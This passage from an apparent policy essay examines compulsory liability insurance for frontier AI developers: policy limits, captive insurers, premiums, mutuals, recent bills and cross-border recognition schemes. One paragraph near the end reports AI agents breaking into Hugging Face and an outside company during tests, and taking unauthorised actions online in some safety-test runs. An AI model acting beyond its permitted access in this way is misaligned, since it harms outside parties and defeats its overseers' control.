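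Finally, states have to be willing to turn ships away and accept the loss of trade. The United States risked a third of the world's seaborne oil trade in 1994 because it expected owners to give in. Japan in 2012 and India more recently put getting the oil ahead of upholding the insurance rule, so they guaranteed or approved other cover. An importer is most tempted to do this when the cargo is cheap or scarce, and might be similarly tempted by a powerful AI model that its neighbours had refused to admit.

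## An insurance requirement for AI developers that crosses borders

An AI model reaches its customers without passing through a port, so a government that required developers to hold liability insurance would have to check for it somewhere else. It would also have to decide which policies to accept, because a $50 million policy that excluded cyberattacks would pay the victims of the $3 billion attack on the hospitals nothing.

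### A broad requirement or a narrow one

One of the two designs Trout compares is a broad, shallow requirement. It would require many developers, and the businesses that use their models, to each hold about $100 million of cover against many kinds of harm. Insurers could add exclusions, and almost any insurer would qualify. Trout expects several insurers to compete for an early share of the market and the claims data that comes with it. Competition would push premiums down, and most insurers would wait for claims before studying the risk closely.

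Insurers would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them. An insurance insider told Trout that if the law forbade this exclusion but kept the coverage limit low, insurers might at best set up a working group on the subject. The largest developers would probably avoid outside insurers by using captives, which are insurers they own.

Trout prefers a requirement that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to listed catastrophes, but would make each developer carry at least about $2 billion of cover. Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would not count. The insurer would need a financial strength rating of A or better from an agency such as AM Best.

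The narrow design is clearly better for catastrophes. A $100 million policy would pay about 3% of the hospital losses, and a $2 billion policy would pay two-thirds. An insurer with $2 billion at risk on one customer can also justify a team of engineers to inspect that customer. But the narrow design leaves out the businesses that use the models, so it works best alongside a law that channels liability to the developer.

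### Which developers and which harms

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. An insurance requirement that copied this definition would not cover a well-funded laboratory that trained dangerous models but had not yet sold anything. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover it.

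Trout lists harms that a policy may not exclude, including failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and systemic failures caused by the widespread use of AI agents. Insurers usually exclude such losses. The law should also settle whether a war exclusion applies when a foreign government's hackers misuse a model. Otherwise the hospitals could spend years in a dispute like Merck's with its insurers over NotPetya.

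Another choice is whether the $2 billion limit applies to each event or to the whole year. Suppose the hospital attack happens in March and uses up an annual limit. The developer would then have no cover until the policy renewed, unless it bought the limit back. The law could require it to do so at once or stop releasing models.

Trout does not derive the $2 billion figure from an estimate of likely harm. Pricing AI disasters, as *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) recommends, would give legislators a better basis for choosing the limit.

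### Which insurers qualify and how a developer proves its cover

Trout would bar captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, because a captive shares its owner's interests and so would do little to correct an overconfident chief executive or slow a company racing its rivals. Trout also fears that if the richest developers insured themselves, the others would struggle to find cover.

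The case against barring captive insurers is strongest for a company such as Anthropic, which could pay a $2 billion claim from its own funds. Making it buy outside insurance adds little to what victims could collect, so any benefit has to come from the insurer's pricing and inspections. If the insurer did those badly, the company would be paying premiums for little benefit.

A ban on captives would be easy to evade. A highly rated insurer could issue the policy, keep 1% of the risk and pass the rest to the developer's captive as reinsurance. To give the insurer a reason to inspect, the law would have to make it keep a larger share or pass the risk to reinsurers the developer does not own. The minimum rating does not solve this problem, since it measures an insurer's ability to pay, not its understanding of AI.

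The simplest proof of cover is a certificate that the regulator confirms directly with the insurer and lists in a public register. The insurer should have to give the regulator perhaps 60 days' notice before cancelling, so the developer has time to find a replacement. A port can refuse an uninsured ship, but switching off a model that hospitals rely on could injure patients. If cover lapses, a regulator might therefore stop new training and releases at once, but give the developer a few months to find a new insurer for its existing services or close them.

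Victims should be able to claim directly from the insurer. Otherwise the widow in Nairobi would first have to win against the developer. Under article 18 of Rome II, a victim may claim directly if the law governing the tort or the law governing the insurance contract allows it. If the policy were governed by a law that allowed direct claims, she could claim from the insurer even if Kenyan law did not allow it, provided that she found a court with jurisdiction over the insurer. The law should also stop the insurer from refusing to pay her because the developer lied on its application. The insurer could pay her and then recover the money from the developer.

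### What $2 billion of cover would cost

Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for an annual premium of about 6–10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%. At 6–10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year.

A leading developer could afford this. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). At that pace, the premium would be about 0.4–0.6% of annual revenue, although the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. A start-up with $30 million in revenue could not pay even the low end of the premium range. Trout suggests that the cover required of smaller developers could rise with the scale of their activity.

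The price is high compared with the claims an insurer might expect. In the earlier example of a 1% annual chance of a $30 billion loss, a $2 billion policy would pay out $20 million a year on average, and the developer would pay six to ten times that, or $120–200 million a year. A large markup can strengthen the incentive to take precautions. If the insurer halved the premium for a developer that took the $80 million precaution, the developer would save $60–100 million a year in premiums alone. But part of the markup exists because insurers know so little about the risk, and one precaution might not reduce that part.

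But insurers may be unwilling to sell $2 billion of cover at these rates. Trout expects them not to offer much more than $500 million unless governments intervene, and proposes two remedies. Developers could form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If developers did not form one, regulators could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers would have to join. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and probably do less to prevent accidents.

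*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) develops the idea of a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research. Rivals can cooperate in this way. Many of the largest American law firms insure themselves through mutuals even though they compete fiercely for clients (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

A new AI mutual would still be fragile. If ten developers each paid $150 million a year, it would collect $1.5 billion a year and need 16 months without claims to build up $2 billion. A $2 billion claim before then would exhaust its funds unless members had also put in capital or the mutual had bought reinsurance. If the same flaw affected three members' models, the mutual could face three such claims at once.

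A compulsory pool would have a different weakness. American regulators could force insurers licensed in their states to join, but not insurers that do business only in Europe or Asia. Some insurers might also leave a state to avoid joining.

Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurance policies with limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. A law that required $2 billion of coverage in 2027 could therefore stop frontier development because nobody sold such a policy. Some people who fear AI might welcome that, but a government that wants to stop development should do so openly. The law could instead require $500 million at first and raise the figure as insurers' capacity grew.

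### Bills and proposals in 2025 and 2026

American officials have focused on who is liable and what developers must disclose. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough.

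Several proposals in Congress would make liability firmer. The AI LEAD Act of 2025, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes AI systems as products and would require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) covers a draft from March that would give developers and the businesses that use their models a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Representative Lori Trahan offered a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. In principle, that would help people in the widow's position.

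Other proposals rely more on supervision. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June, would make large frontier developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Extending that power to cover proof of insurance would be a fairly small step.

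Some state proposals would weaken an insurance requirement by reducing liability. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a frontier developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill went back to a committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. An Ohio bill would have the state license private organisations to verify AI systems, and courts would presume that the developer of a verified system was not liable for the risks that were checked. CSIS reports that a claimant could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. Insurance against such limited liability would be cheap, and insurers would have little reason to inspect developers.

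AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead of these verification bodies, because an insurer has to pay for the harm a dangerous model causes, while a verifier that approves one loses nothing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory insurance like the nuclear industry's. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) would combine compulsory insurance with an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for the largest ones.

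The European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems in 2020, but the European Commission left this requirement out of its abandoned liability directive. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so it seems unlikely to adopt a demanding insurance rule soon.

### Compensation schemes in other fields

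Tran compares government arrangements for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. Several principles from these fields could apply to AI, including strict liability, channelling, shared compensation funds and pooled insurance. Tran does not propose a particular institution, because rivalry between governments makes a binding agreement unlikely.

The vaccine schemes come closest to what the widow needs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in up to 92 poorer countries, including Kenya, could apply for a lump sum after a serious injury from vaccines supplied through the COVAX programme. They did not have to prove fault, and a small levy on each dose helped pay for the scheme. The levy was easy to collect because COVAX bought and distributed the doses, but there is no similar buyer between AI developers and their users.

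Nuclear liability treaties offer the fullest legal model. They make the operator of a plant liable, require it to hold insurance, and usually give one country's courts jurisdiction over all claims from an accident. Other member states must recognise the judgments. But the treaties bind only their members. The Soviet Union belonged to none of them when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to farmers abroad whose produce was contaminated. Using a single country's courts also suits a reactor better than an AI agent, which can cause damage in 50 countries at once.

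Financial rescues are much faster than lawsuits. So is the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, another of Tran's examples, through which European states send one another emergency teams and supplies. A similar arrangement for AI could help Kenya restore its hospital networks before any court had decided who was liable, but it would encourage developers to take care only if they paid for it. A treaty can also fail because too few governments ratify it for it to take effect, as happened to a 1999 protocol that would have required exporters of hazardous waste to hold insurance.

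### Four routes across borders

Without a treaty, a government with a large market could still require developers to carry insurance before selling their models there. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models outside the Union to appoint a representative there, with some exceptions for open models. A regulator could ask that representative for an insurance certificate, and the agents described in the AI LEAD Act could serve the same purpose in the United States. If a developer sold its model without insurance, the regulator could fine the developer and order local cloud companies to stop serving the model. A developer might leave a small market such as Kenya rather than buy insurance, but leaving Europe or the United States would be much harder.

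The regulator would have to choose where the insurance applied. If a European rule required cover only for harm in Europe, the policy would not pay the widow. A rule that required worldwide cover would protect her, but developers would pass some of the extra cost on to European customers. Governments may be reluctant to impose that cost on their own voters.

Governments could also agree to accept one another's certificates. Motor insurers in Europe and some neighbouring countries do this through the Green Card system. If a Turkish driver injures someone in Germany, a bureau of German insurers handles the claim under German law and recovers the money through its Turkish counterpart. Kenya and other African countries have a similar scheme, the Yellow Card. An AI version could let the widow claim from a bureau in Nairobi, which would recover the money from the developer's insurer.

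Governments can recognise one another's insurance certificates without having identical laws. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a developer could have met the publication conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules. A Connecticut law of June 2026 creates a pilot scheme for AI verifiers and orders a study of whether to recognise other states' schemes. But a government might issue certificates for worthless policies to attract developers, so members would need common minimum terms and the power to reject one another's insurers.

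Customers and cloud companies could require AI developers to carry insurance without waiting for any government. CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have the right cover. A hospital group's contract could require a developer to carry $2 billion of cover and to tell the group if the policy lapsed. Cloud companies could include the same terms when they rent computing power to developers. But few customers have much leverage over frontier developers, and even large companies report accepting terms from them that they would refuse from other suppliers. Some of the biggest cloud companies are also developers themselves or own shares in one.

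Reinsurers could impose common terms on insurers in many countries. For example, they could refuse to reinsure any policy that covers a frontier developer without requiring outside testing. Lloyd's of London used its central authority in a similar way in 2019, when it told insurers in its market to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. But reinsurers can spread exclusions as easily as safety conditions.

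Reinsurers also risk competition claims if they agree on terms with each other. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), American states accused insurers and London reinsurers of conspiring to restrict liability cover in the United States. The Supreme Court allowed claims against the London reinsurers to proceed under American competition law, even though they had acted abroad. Each reinsurer would be safer setting its own terms, or following terms that a government had ordered.

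### Five difficult cases

| Case | Condition of sale | Recognised certificates | Customer and cloud contracts | Reinsurers' terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer with state-backed cover | Works if a local insurer must guarantee payment | Works if members trust the Chinese insurer | Customers can reject the cover | State reinsurance can avoid them |
| Downloadable model with no seller | Reaches businesses that host or use it | Same gap for private copies | Reaches copies on rented computers | Reach only insured users |
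| Model still in internal testing | Works if the policy must cover the laboratory | Works if the policy must cover the laboratory | Cloud company can require cover before training | Can require or exclude such cover |
| Loss far above the limit | Pays only the limit | Could add a shared fund | Pays only the limit | Affect how high the limit can be |
| Government that exempts its supplier | Still applies to civilian sales abroad | Others can refuse to recognise the exemption | Government can drop the term | Cannot override the exemption |

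Even a Chinese state insurer with ample money and a high rating might not pay foreign victims during a political dispute, when capital controls or sanctions could stop the transfer. A European regulator could require that a European insurer issue the policy and reinsure it with the Chinese company. The European insurer would owe the victims even if the Chinese company didn't pay its share, so it would probably demand collateral. This requirement would not reach a Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe, even if its AI agent caused harm there.

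Downloadable models are harder to insure. A government could require the developer to hold cover for ten years after publication, but the insurer could not monitor the copies or end the risk by cancelling the policy. It would charge a great deal or refuse, and the requirement might in effect ban publishing such models. Governments could instead require cover from the companies that host or use them. For private copies, they could borrow from motor insurance in Britain, where insurers jointly fund a bureau that pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. This would give victims someone to claim from, though careful AI developers would be paying for strangers' misuse.

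An insurance requirement should apply before a model goes on sale, because models can harm outsiders during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test, and Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. According to CSIS, it asked for $100 million worth of computing power to support community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed.

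The EU could require any developer that sells even one product there to insure all its work, including tests in California. That would cover companies like OpenAI but not a developer that had never sold a model. Such a developer's home government could stop it from training without insurance, and so could a cloud company that rented it the computers.

None of the four routes provides enough money for a very large loss. If victims of a $30 billion disaster shared a $2 billion policy in proportion to their losses, each would receive less than 7 cents on the dollar. If the insurer paid claims in the order they arrived, large companies with lawyers might collect everything before most victims had filed. The law should therefore put the money into one fund and reserve part of it for deaths and injuries. Any further compensation would have to come from the developer's assets or a government backstop.

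*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that American legal protections for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies that supply the military from liability, even for risks they should have anticipated. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a military contractor whose equipment followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications. A general-purpose model designed solely by its developer would fit that rule less well, but Congress could grant a wider exemption.

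Other countries could still require insurance for civilian sales of the same model, but that would not help if the supplier sold only to its own government. Under the tanker treaty, a state-owned ship that trades commercially can go without insurance if it carries a certificate showing that the state will cover its liability up to the treaty limit. A government that exempted an AI supplier could make the same promise to victims, though few governments seem likely to do so for secret military work.

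### Objections

Critics of private regulation fear that it would displace public regulation and leave governments without the expertise to control AI. Trout accepts that this could happen but replies that the two can support each other. Insurers can try out a safety rule before governments adopt it, and the threat of legislation can keep private standards strict.

The reply is convincing only if governments keep their own inspectors. An insurer with a $2 billion limit has no financial reason to distinguish between a $3 billion disaster and a $300 billion one, since it would pay the same for either. Legislators could also treat insurance as a substitute for liability or safety rules, much as SB 3444 would have accepted published documents in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

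Insurers might also lobby to reduce their customers' liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people counterbalance them, and that courts in many countries tend to award more when a defendant has insurance. A study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s also found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence on them. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary insurers, but a mutual owned by AI developers would share their political interests. Many victims of a cross-border disaster would live abroad and have no vote in the country where the mutual lobbied.

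Large developers could benefit if the cost of insurance kept out smaller ones. Scaling the required cover to revenue or activity would help, but neither is a good measure of risk, because a small company with one very capable model could cause as much harm as a large one. A mutual run by established developers might also refuse to insure a new competitor. A government could require the mutual to accept any developer that met published safety standards, with the compulsory pool as a fallback. Barring captive insurers would also help newcomers by keeping the richest companies in the shared insurance market.

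In June 2026 the United States restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them from every user to avoid breaking the rules, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. The withdrawal did not require any insurer to refuse cover, and few insurers could have acted so quickly. These events make it harder to argue that insurance would be for AI what CSIS says cyber insurance was, "the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology."

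Supporters of an insurance requirement can reply that an emergency order depends on officials noticing the danger, and that it provides no money for people already hurt. Insurance would make a developer pay for risk every year, including years when no official was watching. It might also partly protect people in countries such as Kenya, whose governments cannot order a Californian company to withdraw a model worldwide.
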